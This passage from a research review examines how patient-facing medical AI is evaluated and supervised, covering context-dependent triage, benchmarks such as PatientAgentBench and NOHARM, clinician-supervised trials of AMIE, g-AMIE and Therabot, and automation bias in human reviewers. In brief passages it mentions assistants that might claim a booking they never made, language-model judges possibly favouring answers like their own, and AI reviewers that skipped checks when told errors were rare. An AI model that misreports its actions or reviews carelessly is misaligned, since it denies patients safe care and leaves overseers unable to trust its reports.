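Each layer of clinical context (the patient's record, local protocols and the care that can be booked) can change the correct answer. In an invented example, a 52-year-old woman writes at 2 p.m. on a Thursday that she has had stomach pain since yesterday and is taking a weight-loss injection. She asks whether this is normal.

Drugs such as semaglutide often cause nausea and stomach discomfort. Less often, patients taking them develop gallstones or pancreatitis, a dangerous inflammation of the pancreas. A good answer based only on her message would say that mild pain is common, ask how bad hers is, and tell her to seek emergency care if the pain is severe and persistent, spreads to her back, or comes with repeated vomiting. Suppose she replies that the pain is moderate but has not gone away.

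| Information available | Best answer | What a scorer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Her messages | Contact a clinician soon; go to hospital if warning signs appear | Whether the advice is safe for most people who would write this |
| Plus her record: pancreatitis two years ago, dose raised last week | Be assessed today, and don't take the next dose before then | Whether the answer uses her history |
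| Plus the local protocol: a same-day blood test for pancreatitis, or the emergency department if the clinic cannot do one | Have that blood test today | Whether the answer follows the protocol |
| Plus the booking system: a 15:30 appointment with a blood test | Take the 15:30 appointment; go to hospital sooner if the pain gets worse | Whether the appointment exists and is in her name |

The answer in the first row is reasonable, but it becomes under-triage once the record shows her earlier pancreatitis. If the clinic had no appointments left, the protocol would send her to the emergency department, even though her condition would be the same. A scorer who knows only what she typed cannot tell these situations apart. Two careful physicians could also disagree about the first row because they assume different records or clinics.

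More information does not always make the advice safer. In the ChatGPT Health test, adding measurements raised accuracy on the clear cases from 55% to 78%, mainly by reducing needless alarm. In the emergencies, under-triage was 56% with measurements and 47% without. That difference may be due to chance because there were so few cases, but there was no sign that measurements reduced under-triage.

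A detail in the record can also mislead a model. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes research at UT Southwestern Medical Center that used real emergency records. The researchers paired patients who had looked equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later got worse, and asked AI models whom to see first. Adding a single stigmatising detail to the record moved some of the high-risk patients down the queue.

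### Tests that include a record or a doctor's summary

In *PatientAgentBench*, Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues (2026) at Amazon built a test with two of the three layers. They used a language model to create 1,200 simulated patients with histories, medications and personalities. The AI assistant receives the patient's record but has to find out through conversation why the patient is writing. It also has 15 tools for tasks such as booking an appointment, requesting a refill or joining a queue for a video visit. Booking an appointment removes the slot from the simulated clinic's calendar, so a scorer can check whether the assistant made the booking or only claimed to.

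Two language models score each conversation from 1 to 5 on six qualities, with 3 as a pass. The ten models tested had pass rates of 32% to 88% for triage and at least 93% for completing the patient's task. Assistants often carried out an administrative request without asking about symptoms. An assistant could therefore book the woman with stomach pain an appointment for next week, as she asked, but fail at triage. The best models also used the record to prevent harm. For example, GPT-5.5 declined to support a beta-blocker for a patient with asthma, which such drugs can worsen.

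The four strongest models passed on clinical safety in 98% or 99% of conversations. These figures need some caution because a routine conversation with little opportunity to show safe or unsafe behaviour scores 4 by default. The two scoring models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were also the highest-ranked in the test. They did not see which model had written each conversation, but they may still have scored answers higher when these resembled their own. Vatanparvar and colleagues compared the models' scores with clinicians' scores for 75 conversations. The scores were within one point of each other 79% to 93% of the time, depending on the quality being scored, but a one-point difference can turn a pass into a fail.

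The simulated clinic in PatientAgentBench has doctors, appointments and medication records, but no clinical protocols of its own. The scoring criteria are the same for every conversation, so an assistant cannot earn credit for knowing, for example, that the clinic wants a blood test the same day.

NOHARM, a benchmark that Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues released in December 2025, tests more closely for what an answer leaves out. It uses 100 real questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists, so the context comes as a doctor's summary of the case. Specialists rated how much harm each possible action could do or prevent. In that first version, omissions accounted for about three quarters of the models' harmful errors. For the woman on the weight-loss drug, an answer could be entirely correct and still be dangerous because it does not mention the blood test. NOHARM does not measure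 whether the doctor who asked would have ordered the test anyway, or whether a patient could have understood the answer.

OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) announces a link to Epic's record system and reports a test of answers that draw on connected patient records. Physicians rated 99.1% of responses safe across 4,363 ratings, which leaves about 39 ratings that did not call the response safe. The 27 tasks included preparing for a visit, reviewing medications and summarising a patient for the next clinician. OpenAI's examples are all for healthcare staff, who can check the answer against the chart, so the result is weak evidence about the safety of advice to a patient at home. The announcement does not define "safe", explain how OpenAI chose the cases, or describe how serious the unsafe answers were. It also gives no results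 for the same tasks without the record, so the benefit of connecting it is unknown.

These tests have difficulty detecting mistakes in the record. Suppose another hospital treated the woman's pancreatitis and her own clinic never heard about it. An assistant that relied on the clinic's record would give her the reassuring answer, and a scorer using the same record would mark it correct. PatientAgentBench rewards an assistant for noticing gaps, and about 2% of its cases contain contradictions, such as a pregnancy in a male patient. Such contradictions are much easier to spot than a plausible medication list that is six months out of date. Researchers could test for less obvious errors by giving the simulated patient the true history, putting a mistake in the record, and scoring whether the assistant asks the question that would reveal it.

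None of the tests follows the patient after the last message. In PatientAgentBench, the simulated patient ends the conversation once the request is resolved, and a confirmed 15:30 appointment counts as a success. A real patient might feel better before the appointment and stay at home, or have nobody to drive her to the clinic. Many of the Portuguese symptom-checker users did something other than what they had planned. To learn whether patients go to their appointments, researchers need real patients, in a study or in a live service such as PatientGPT.

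## Studies in which a clinician watched or approved the advice

In some studies of patient-facing AI, a clinician checks the advice before the patient receives it, during the conversation, or soon afterwards. These checks protect patients but also affect what the studies can measure.

### Approval before release: the g-AMIE study

Vedadi and colleagues used actors as patients to test g-AMIE ("guardrailed AMIE"), a system whose advice a clinician must approve before the patient receives it. A rule bars g-AMIE from giving individual medical advice, which includes any diagnosis of the particular patient and any recommendation tailored to them, such as a test, a drug or a referral. When one actor asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE answered that it could not discuss specific possibilities at that time.

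The study used 60 scenarios, half involving conditions that British guidance expects physician associates to handle independently and half involving conditions it does not. Actors played each scenario three times, once each with g-AMIE, an early-career primary care physician, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians had to follow the same rule against giving advice as g-AMIE, and they wrote the same kind of note and draft message. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the cases without knowing who had taken the history. Another 19 physicians judged the results.

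| | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept to the rule against individual advice | 90% | 72% | 92% |
| Reviewing physician sent the message, edited or not | 93% | 80% | 93% |
| Most likely diagnosis was correct | 82% | 53% | 63% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68% | 35% | 43% |

A physician's approval was weak evidence that the advice was good. The reviewing physicians sent nearly all of g-AMIE's messages, but the independent judges thought they had made the right decision in only half of its cases, and in 40% and 28% of the cases handled by the two groups of clinicians. In 43% of g-AMIE's cases, the judges thought the physician had not edited the message appropriately.

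The judges also rated the notes before and after editing. The physicians' edits improved g-AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. When a clinician had written the draft, edits helped more often, in 10 to 12 scenarios per group. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that this difference may partly be regression towards the mean, since edits to a strong draft are less likely to improve it and more likely to make it worse. Edits did improve g-AMIE's follow-up recommendations, and the physicians could generally correct details that the system had got wrong. In one case, a missed detail, pain in the upper right abdomen, led g-AMIE to rate an inflamed gallbladder as less likely.

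Under-triage remained a problem. The judges found several plans that failed to send a patient to more urgent care when the patient needed it, but few that sent a patient there without good reason. The reviewing physicians often edited plans to add a step up in care, so they were at least looking for this error.

The physicians had no special training for the task, and the screen let them only send the message or request a follow-up consultation. In interviews, they said they wanted to be able to phone the patient, arrange tests or call an ambulance. With those options they might have made different decisions. Stutz and Harris (2025), in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, point out that each case was rated only once, although raters had disagreed considerably in earlier studies. They also say the study probably underestimates the clinicians, because the team designed the workflow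 around an AI and physicians are not used to withholding their opinion from a patient. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the work and employs the researchers.

### Live supervision at Beth Israel Deaconess

In the AMIE study in Boston, AMIE told real patients directly what might be wrong. Brodeur and colleagues ran the study at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center from April to November 2025. Seven board-certified internists shared the supervision, watching by screen share with their cameras off and talking to each patient afterwards. They could stop a chat if they saw immediate danger, serious distress over the AI or potential clinical harm, or if the patient asked them to. The team paused recruitment after the first ten patients to read the transcripts and check that the supervision was working, then continued without changing the protocol.

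Supervisors did not stop any of the 100 conversations, but they addressed the patient three times. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, which the patient did not have. Another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE's statement that the patient's operation was in the future, when it had already taken place.

By the rule of three, zero stops in 100 conversations gives a 95% upper bound of about 3%. The result is therefore consistent with up to 300 stops a day in a service that handles 10,000 similar conversations daily. After 50 conversations, the team replaced the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses were slow. Each model alone had zero stops in about 50 conversations, which gives a looser bound of 6%. The three remarks give a rate of 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6% to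 8.5%.

These figures apply only to the kind of patient the study accepted. Besides emergencies, it excluded pregnant patients and anyone whose main complaint concerned mental health. Participants also had to speak English as their primary language and own a laptop or desktop computer, because screen sharing did not work on phones. They tended to be younger than the practice's other urgent care patients, more than half of whom were over 60.

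Even this careful screening missed two people who met the exclusion criteria, one for pregnancy and one for mental health. The clinic did not discover this until the chat, because the reason recorded for their appointment was not what they really wanted to discuss. A public chatbot has no clinic staff to screen its users. AMIE also did not send any patients to emergency care, so the study provides no evidence on whether it would have recognised that Marta needed to go to hospital.

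The patients had another safeguard, an appointment with a clinician who was supposed to have AMIE's transcript and summary. Ninety-eight of the 100 attended. The other two later saw their own doctors, and their records showed no harm from the missed visit. The treating clinicians returned 60 surveys and reported in 16 (27%) that they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary before the visit. The surveys therefore indicate that the clinician had read AMIE's output before 44 of the 98 visits. The main obstacle was that AMIE was not connected to the clinic's record system, so research staff had to store each transcript securely and then email it to the clinician. If a service counts this reading as a safety check, it should record whether anyone opened the file.

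### Reading messages soon after they are sent

It is practical for a clinician to watch a single conversation live before an appointment, but much less so to watch a chatbot that people can use at any hour for weeks, such as Therabot, a therapy chatbot developed at Dartmouth College. Its 2025 trial randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to Therabot or a waiting list. The 106 people in the Therabot group had unlimited access for four weeks and could keep using it for another four.

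Clinicians supervised all of Therabot's responses, according to *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a scoping review. Brodeur and colleagues report that staff contacted participants after an inappropriate response or an immediate safety concern, so a participant could read a bad reply before anyone corrected it. Therabot also showed a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line if it detected suicidal thoughts. Vedadi and colleagues describe a system in which a conversation could reach a human clinician within minutes.

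*Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, reports that staff stepped in 28 times. Fifteen interventions concerned safety, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 corrected inappropriate responses, such as medical advice. About 95% of the participants assigned to the chatbot, Therabot, used it, and they sent an average of 260 messages each, or roughly 26,000 in total. If Therabot replied once to each message, staff corrected about one reply in 2,000. But with about 100 users, the 13 corrections could mean that as many as one user in eight received a reply that needed correcting.

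Therabot's 15 safety interventions do not show that it is more dangerous than AMIE, which had no stops in 100 patients. AMIE's patients each had one conversation, and the Boston study excluded the complaints that Therabot was designed to treat. The interventions may also reflect how ill Therabot's participants were, rather than what the chatbot told them. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), the trial's first author, Michael Heinz, says a study team must be ready to intervene, "possibly right away". He does not think any generative AI is ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

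Other chatbot studies have used lighter monitoring. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, software flagged worrying messages and a clinician promptly reviewed every alert. Eight percent of participants triggered at least one alert, but none needed a phone call. The pilot had excluded higher-risk users, so its workload is a poor guide to that of a public service. In *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging*, staff read the conversations two or three times a week, so a harmful suggestion could go uncorrected for days. That delay may be acceptable for advice about nicotine cravings but would be far too long for Marta. In the scoping review, most of the other mental health studies reported no human monitoring while people were using the chatbot.

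| System | When a clinician or staff member checks | What the patient may have read by then |
|---|---|---|
| g-AMIE | Before the patient receives any individual advice | Questions and general replies |
| AMIE in Boston | During the chat and straight after it | The possible diagnoses, for a few minutes |
| Therabot | Soon after each message | The uncorrected reply |
| Quit-smoking chatbot | Two or three times a week | Several days of replies |

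### How supervision changes what a study measures

If a supervisor had told Marta to ignore the chatbot and go to hospital, her case would count towards the study's good results, even though following the chatbot's advice might have harmed her. This bias is the opposite of the one in audits of sepsis alerts, where successful treatment can make a good model look bad.

A log of interventions helps researchers estimate how much harm a chatbot would have caused without supervision. Suppose supervisors watch 1,000 conversations and step in for 16 patients, and four other patients come to harm. Without the log, anyone reading the results would know only about those four. If none of the interventions made things worse, the unsupervised chatbot would have harmed between 4 and 20 patients, depending on how many of the 16 would have come to harm. Independent clinicians can narrow the range by reading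 the uncorrected advice and judging how likely it was to cause harm.

To make this possible, the log must include the advice exactly as the system wrote it, the model version, what the supervisor changed and why, and when the patient saw each version. Approval before release makes such a log easy to keep, because the draft is complete before anyone changes it. Vedadi and colleagues kept both the drafts and the edited versions, and found that the physicians' edits sometimes made g-AMIE's diagnoses worse. With only the final messages, they could not have separated the physicians' mistakes from the system's.

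Live supervision is harder to record this way because an intervention changes the rest of the conversation. If a supervisor asks Marta about missed insulin, nobody can know whether the chatbot would have asked in its next reply. Researchers could have a copy of the chatbot continue the conversation with a simulated patient, but simulated patients have been a poor substitute for real people.

Brodeur and colleagues examined uncorrected advice in another way. AMIE wrote a management plan for every patient, but the researchers stored it without showing it to the patient or the treating clinician, in effect running a silent trial inside a supervised one. Eight physicians later rated the plans from AMIE and the clinicians without being told which was which. They found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective.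 However, with a sample of 98 patients, the study could easily have missed a rare, dangerous recommendation. The clinicians also had an advantage because they could examine the patient and read the medical record, and many had read AMIE's transcript.

The treating clinicians were sent AMIE's list of possible diagnoses, which complicates the accuracy figures. The list included the final diagnosis in 88 of 98 cases and ranked it first in 55. Three physicians determined the final diagnosis from each patient's record eight weeks after the visit, without seeing AMIE's output, but the treating clinicians had written much of that record. In 52 cases no test confirmed the diagnosis. If AMIE's list influenced a clinician in one of those cases, it helped determine the diagnosis used to score AMIE. In 57% of the 44 surveys from clinicians who had read the output, the clinician thought it had definitely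 or probably changed what they did. However, AMIE was also highly accurate in the 46 cases that a test did confirm, so this effect probably doesn't explain most of the result.

The Therabot trial also measured the combined benefit of a chatbot and staff oversight. Symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51% in the Therabot group, which had the chatbot and staff who read the conversations and contacted people in difficulty. The waiting-list group had neither. A company that offered the chatbot without the staff therefore could not assume the same result.

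Researchers cannot tell from even a perfect log what patients would have done with the uncorrected advice, since many people do not follow what a symptom checker tells them. Patients may also behave differently when they know that a physician is watching. Brodeur and colleagues think their participants were probably less likely to challenge AMIE with claims they had found online. Such challenges can make a language model's answers less safe, but a log of supervised conversations would contain few examples of that failure.

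### Physician time and waiting

Brodeur and colleagues describe their supervision as resource intensive. If, for example, each patient took 25 minutes of a supervisor's time, including the set-up and the conversation afterwards, the 100 patients would have needed about 42 hours of physician time. The supervisors made three remarks and never called a stop, and the patients then saw another clinician at their appointment. This use of time would be hard to justify in a permanent service, because a physician could see the patient in the same 25 minutes.

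Supervision also made AMIE harder to use. Patients had to log in with a study account, join a video call and share their screen, and many needed help. About 7% of those enrolled could not finish because of device problems. Errors may be most dangerous for the people most likely to struggle with this set-up, such as older patients with long medication lists.

Reviewing a g-AMIE case before release took about 60% as long as a full text consultation had taken physicians in an earlier study. If such a consultation lasts 20 minutes, the review lasts 12, and a physician can handle 40 patients in an eight-hour day instead of 24. At that rate, a service with 10,000 conversations a day would still need 250 physicians. Reviews of g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviews of the clinicians' cases, probably because g-AMIE wrote longer notes. In interviews, the physicians said editing was mentally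 demanding, partly because they felt they had to write for the patient, for other clinicians and for billing at the same time.

Approval makes every patient wait, including those whose draft was already correct. Suppose 1,000 people write to a service one evening, and ten of them need to go to hospital that night. The AI drafts the right advice for eight of the ten. If the service releases every draft immediately, those eight receive the right advice in time. If every draft waits for a physician who starts work at nine the next morning, none of the ten receives the right advice that night, even if the physician corrects every error. For illnesses that develop this quickly, slow approval can do more harm than no approval.

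One solution is to limit how long the clinician has to review the advice. Mo, a chatbot from the French health company Alan, sends each conversation to a general practitioner, who must rate every reply within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over. Alan excludes high-risk conversations. This works only if enough doctors are available whenever patients write. Dartmouth reports that Therabot's use rose at difficult times such as the middle of the night.

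A service could instead immediately release any draft that tells the patient to go to hospital, and hold any draft that tells the patient to wait until a physician has checked it. An error in a released draft would usually mean an unnecessary trip, and the physician could still catch errors in the held drafts. Marta's draft would have been held, so her safety would have depended on how soon a physician reached it. The service could put messages that mention type 1 diabetes at the front of the queue, and show everyone who is waiting a general list of symptoms that need emergency care. The list would not break a rule like g-AMIE's, because it gives everyone the same advice.

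## Experiments on whether reviewers catch AI errors

A physician's review of Marta's draft helps her only if the physician notices that the advice is wrong. Records of real reviews don't reliably show how often physicians notice errors, because a draft with a missed error looks the same as a draft with no error. Researchers therefore give clinicians a mix of sound advice and advice with planted errors, and measure how often the clinicians miss the errors or how much worse their own answers become.

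### Clinicians who received wrong advice

The closest task to reviewing Marta's draft is editing an AI's reply to a patient's message. Medical Economics describes a 2025 experiment in which Biro and colleagues had primary care physicians edit such drafts, including some with serious errors. Most of the physicians missed serious mistakes, and all but one sent at least one faulty reply. Even a fairly careful reviewer will probably miss at least one error, so the second result doesn't give the catch rate. A physician with a 70% chance of catching each of four harmful drafts has a 24% chance (0.7⁴) of catching all four.

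In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to judge a language model's output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. The researchers gave half of the physicians unaltered recommendations and put errors into three of the six recommendations for the other half. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes these errors as subtle and clinically significant, but identifiable by a trained doctor.

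Physicians offered sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered partly wrong advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). If the scores average all six cases and the errors lowered scores only in the three altered ones, the loss in those three was about 28 points. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so some physicians may not have seen the errors. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that the trial had no untrained group. The trial therefore shows that training did not prevent the problem, but not whether training reduced it.

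Experience helps reviewers catch AI errors, though how much varies between studies. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller test, in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, both with and without an AI that marked some harmless features as aneurysms.

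| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly: right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated clear: no AI | False AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The false findings did not sway the most experienced readers of the brain scans, but the most experienced mammogram readers got fewer than half of the cases right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The brain-scan figures are much less certain because they come from only 30 readings per group in each condition. The mammography figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones, so part of the drop in accuracy may come from losing the help of a correct suggestion.

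A missing warning can also mislead reviewers. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Marta's draft resembles these cases more than it does a false aneurysm, since nothing in it would alarm a hurried physician.

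People do better when their only task is to find mistakes. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites a test with 200 radiology reports into which researchers had put omissions, insertions, misspellings and left-right confusions. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and a group of attending radiologists and trainees caught 80.0%. But many of these errors are visible in the text, whereas a physician needs some medical knowledge to see what is wrong with a calm message about thirst and nausea.

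### Anchoring and time pressure

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured it in 28 pathology experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. The experts judged 20 images unaided and, two weeks later, judged them again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each session they had limited time for half of the images. The AI was a working program, so its errors were real.

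A common model treats the final answer F as a weighted average of the person's initial estimate I and the advice A:

F = (1 − w) × I + w × A

Here w is the weight of the advice, from 0 if the person ignores it to 1 if the person adopts it completely. Suppose a pathologist would have estimated that 20% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, the AI estimates 40%, and w is 0.5. The pathologist's final answer is then 30%. One kind of DNA test needs at least 25% tumour cells, so if 20% was correct, the pathologist would send an unsuitable sample and the test might miss a mutation.

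Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's own, and more when time was short. Giving advice about half the weight is sensible when the adviser is independent and roughly as good as oneself, and the AI did improve the experts' accuracy overall. It becomes a problem when a reviewer gives wrong advice the same weight as right advice. A physician who would have sent Marta to hospital tonight, but has just read "within 24 to 48 hours", might settle on a clinic visit tomorrow morning, which could be too late for her.

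In about 7% of the AI-assisted estimates, an expert who had been on the correct side of the 25% line moved to the wrong side along with the AI. The 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it does not mean that the experts caught 93% of the errors. Some experts might have changed their answers on a second look without AI. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

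Having plenty of time does not guarantee that reviewers will catch AI errors either. Qazi and colleagues allowed an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, and wrong advice still considerably worsened reviewers' performance.

### Why reviewers miss errors

In one experiment, the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they were told it came from an AI or a human expert. Clinicians' failure to catch AI errors may therefore have more to do with how they take advice than with machines. Sánchez considers it plausible that the fluency of language models is to blame, since a confident, well-written draft gives no hint of doubt, but found no study that had tested this directly.

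*Counting the Bandages* (2026) discusses the low-prevalence effect, in which people are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it rarely appears. It also reports an experiment on how trust affects checking, though the reviewers appear to have been AI models. When the researchers told reviewers that 3% of drafts were faulty and the true figure was 30%, the reviewers looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. When given the true figure, they looked something up in every review.

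In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a 2026 survey, healthcare professionals who used AI to draft clinical documents said they verified about 70% of the content on average. Those who trusted the AI less or had encountered errors before checked more. Some may have skimmed passages they had good reason to think safe, but the survey can't distinguish that from carelessness.

The planted-error experiments may overstate how often reviewers catch AI errors in routine work. In the mammography and ChatGPT studies, 30% to 50% of the advice in the faulty conditions was wrong, so attentive readers had frequent reminders to be careful. On the other hand, nobody's health was at stake, and physicians may check more carefully when treating a real patient.

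Sometimes the reviewer lacks the information needed to disagree. *For the record*, a review of software that writes notes from recorded consultations, explains that omissions are especially hard to spot because the reviewer has to notice something absent. Marta's transcript contains no false statement about insulin, but it omits the two missed doses, which a physician would have to think to ask about. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Sánchez suggests that this is why AI works well in mammography and colonoscopy, where a clinician can recheck a marked spot in seconds. Checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one.

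Reviewers can also reject good advice. In a trial of 50 physicians, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on complex written cases and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have prompted it poorly or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test why. If they dismissed sound advice, telling reviewers to be more sceptical could lead them to dismiss more of it.

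### Alert fatigue and override rates

The usual complaint about older decision support is that clinicians ignore it. Clinicians override an alert when they dismiss it and carry on. They develop alert fatigue when they see so many unhelpful warnings that dismissing them becomes a habit. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that override rates for medication alerts can exceed 90%. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites override rates of 49% to 96% across health systems for drug interaction warnings, with a median of 87%, though these figures come from older research.

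Clinicians override some other alerts less often. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, they overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that clinicians overrode 37% of 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes affect how they break down certain painkillers, with rates ranging from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology.

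These percentages are a poor measure of safety on their own. Suppose a clinician sees 100 alerts, ten of which matter. Overriding only the 90 that don't matter would involve no mistakes, but overriding 90 at random would produce the same 90% override rate and miss about nine of the ten that matter.

Clinicians' reasons for overriding alerts help to distinguish good overrides from bad ones. Those who dismissed the blood pressure alert most often said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Any of these could be good care if they followed through. In the painkiller study, clinicians overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had taken painkillers before, but 4% for everyone else. Perhaps they knew that the patient had tolerated the drug, or perhaps they were renewing an old prescription without much thought. A reviewer would have to read the charts to find out.

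Clinicians are sometimes right to ignore an alert. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment they had already completed. At one academic medical centre, doctors and nurses received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and reviewers later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. After the hospital redesigned the system and cut the number of alerts by 75%, acceptance improved.

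Frequent alerts can erode attention even when each one is defensible. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites an NHS study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than nurses who received fewer than ten. Nurses on busier wards may have had both more alerts and less time, so the study can't establish that the number of alerts was the cause. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* recommends tracking response times, reasons and later harm alongside the override rate. A low response to the most urgent alerts, such as the red alerts in a Kenyan trial, would be far more worrying than a high overall override rate.

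A clinician who accepts a bad draft or dismisses a good alert may be doing whatever takes least effort, even though the two mistakes look like opposites. Sending the draft and closing the alert each take one click.

### What 1,000 reviews achieve

Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of an AI's drafts are harmful and reviewers catch 60% of those. Of 1,000 reviewed drafts, 20 would be harmful. Reviewers would stop 12, and 8 would still reach patients. For comparison, *Beyond accuracy and time saved* cites a pilot study of 356 AI-drafted clinical notes in which 5.3% contained an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected.

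At three minutes each, the reviews take 50 hours, or just over four hours for every harmful draft stopped. That may be well worth the time if the harm is a death from ketoacidosis. But the calculation assumes that reviewers never make a safe draft harmful. If they do so with 1% of the 980 safe drafts, they add about ten harms and lose most of the benefit. This is a real possibility, since physicians' edits made g-AMIE's diagnoses worse more often than better.

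A safer AI helps patients less if reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors as errors become rarer. Suppose 2% of drafts are harmful and reviewers catch 60% of those, so eight harmful messages per 1,000 drafts reach patients. If the share of harmful drafts falls to 0.5% and reviewers still catch 60%, two reach patients. If reviewers catch only 20% because errors have become so rare, four do, which is half the original number even though the AI writes a quarter as many harmful drafts.

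Reviewers may also spend much of their time on drafts nobody needs. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 healthcare professionals at a New York health system, who used 19.4% of the drafts. The software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no reply. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) adds that errors and unnecessary details in drafts create extra editing work.

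### Remedies for weak review

Showing the evidence beside the draft is the simplest remedy. Vedadi and colleagues designed g-AMIE's review screen with ten outpatient physicians, who wanted it to include the transcript of the original conversation. The team did not compare this screen with one that lacked the transcript, so its effect on how often physicians catch errors is unknown. One real draft on the screen failed to mention that the patient might need hospital care, and the transcript would reveal that omission only to a physician who was thinking about hospital care.

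For Marta, the medical record would be more useful than the transcript, because it might prompt the physician to ask whether she was taking her insulin. Review can work well when the reviewer has something definite to check against, as with dictated notes. *For the record* reports that human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Explanations written by the AI are a poor substitute for that kind of evidence. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that such explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

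Another proposal is to make reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer. In *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2023) had 50 physicians watch a video of a patient with chest pain, answer questions about triage, risk and treatment, and then reconsider after reading GPT-4's advice. Every physician answered first, so the study cannot show whether this order protects people better than showing the AI's advice first. The pathologists also made their own estimates two weeks before seeing the AI's, and their answers still shifted towards it. That is a weak test of the proposal, since few of them would have remembered their original estimates.

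The opposite order carries some risk. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians received AI suggestions while they were still questioning the patient, and the researchers found a sign of over-reliance. Research on AI reviewers also suggests that hiding the answer works better than warning about it. *Counting the Bandages* cites one study in which language models stayed anchored on earlier scores even when told to disregard them, and another in which removing misleading information restored their ability to find faults. It is uncertain whether clinicians behave the same way.

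Physicians who decide before seeing the AI's draft do most of the work that the AI was supposed to save. Asking them to record only the level of urgency first would take less work. A physician who reads Marta's messages, writes "hospital tonight" and then reads "within 24 to 48 hours" in the draft will almost certainly notice the disagreement. I expect this to help most with under-triage, but nobody in these experiments tried it.

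A service can also plant known errors in its own queue to measure attention, as long as the software stops them from reaching patients. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 45% to 74%. The service can then see whether attention drops late in a shift or after months without an incident. *Counting the Bandages* warns that planted errors can overstate detection, for instance if they are cruder than the AI's own mistakes. Planting errors may also make reviewers more alert, since adding 20 planted errors to 1,000 drafts that already contain 20 harmful ones almost doubles the share of bad drafts. That would be good for patients, but the measured rate would no longer apply once the planting stopped.

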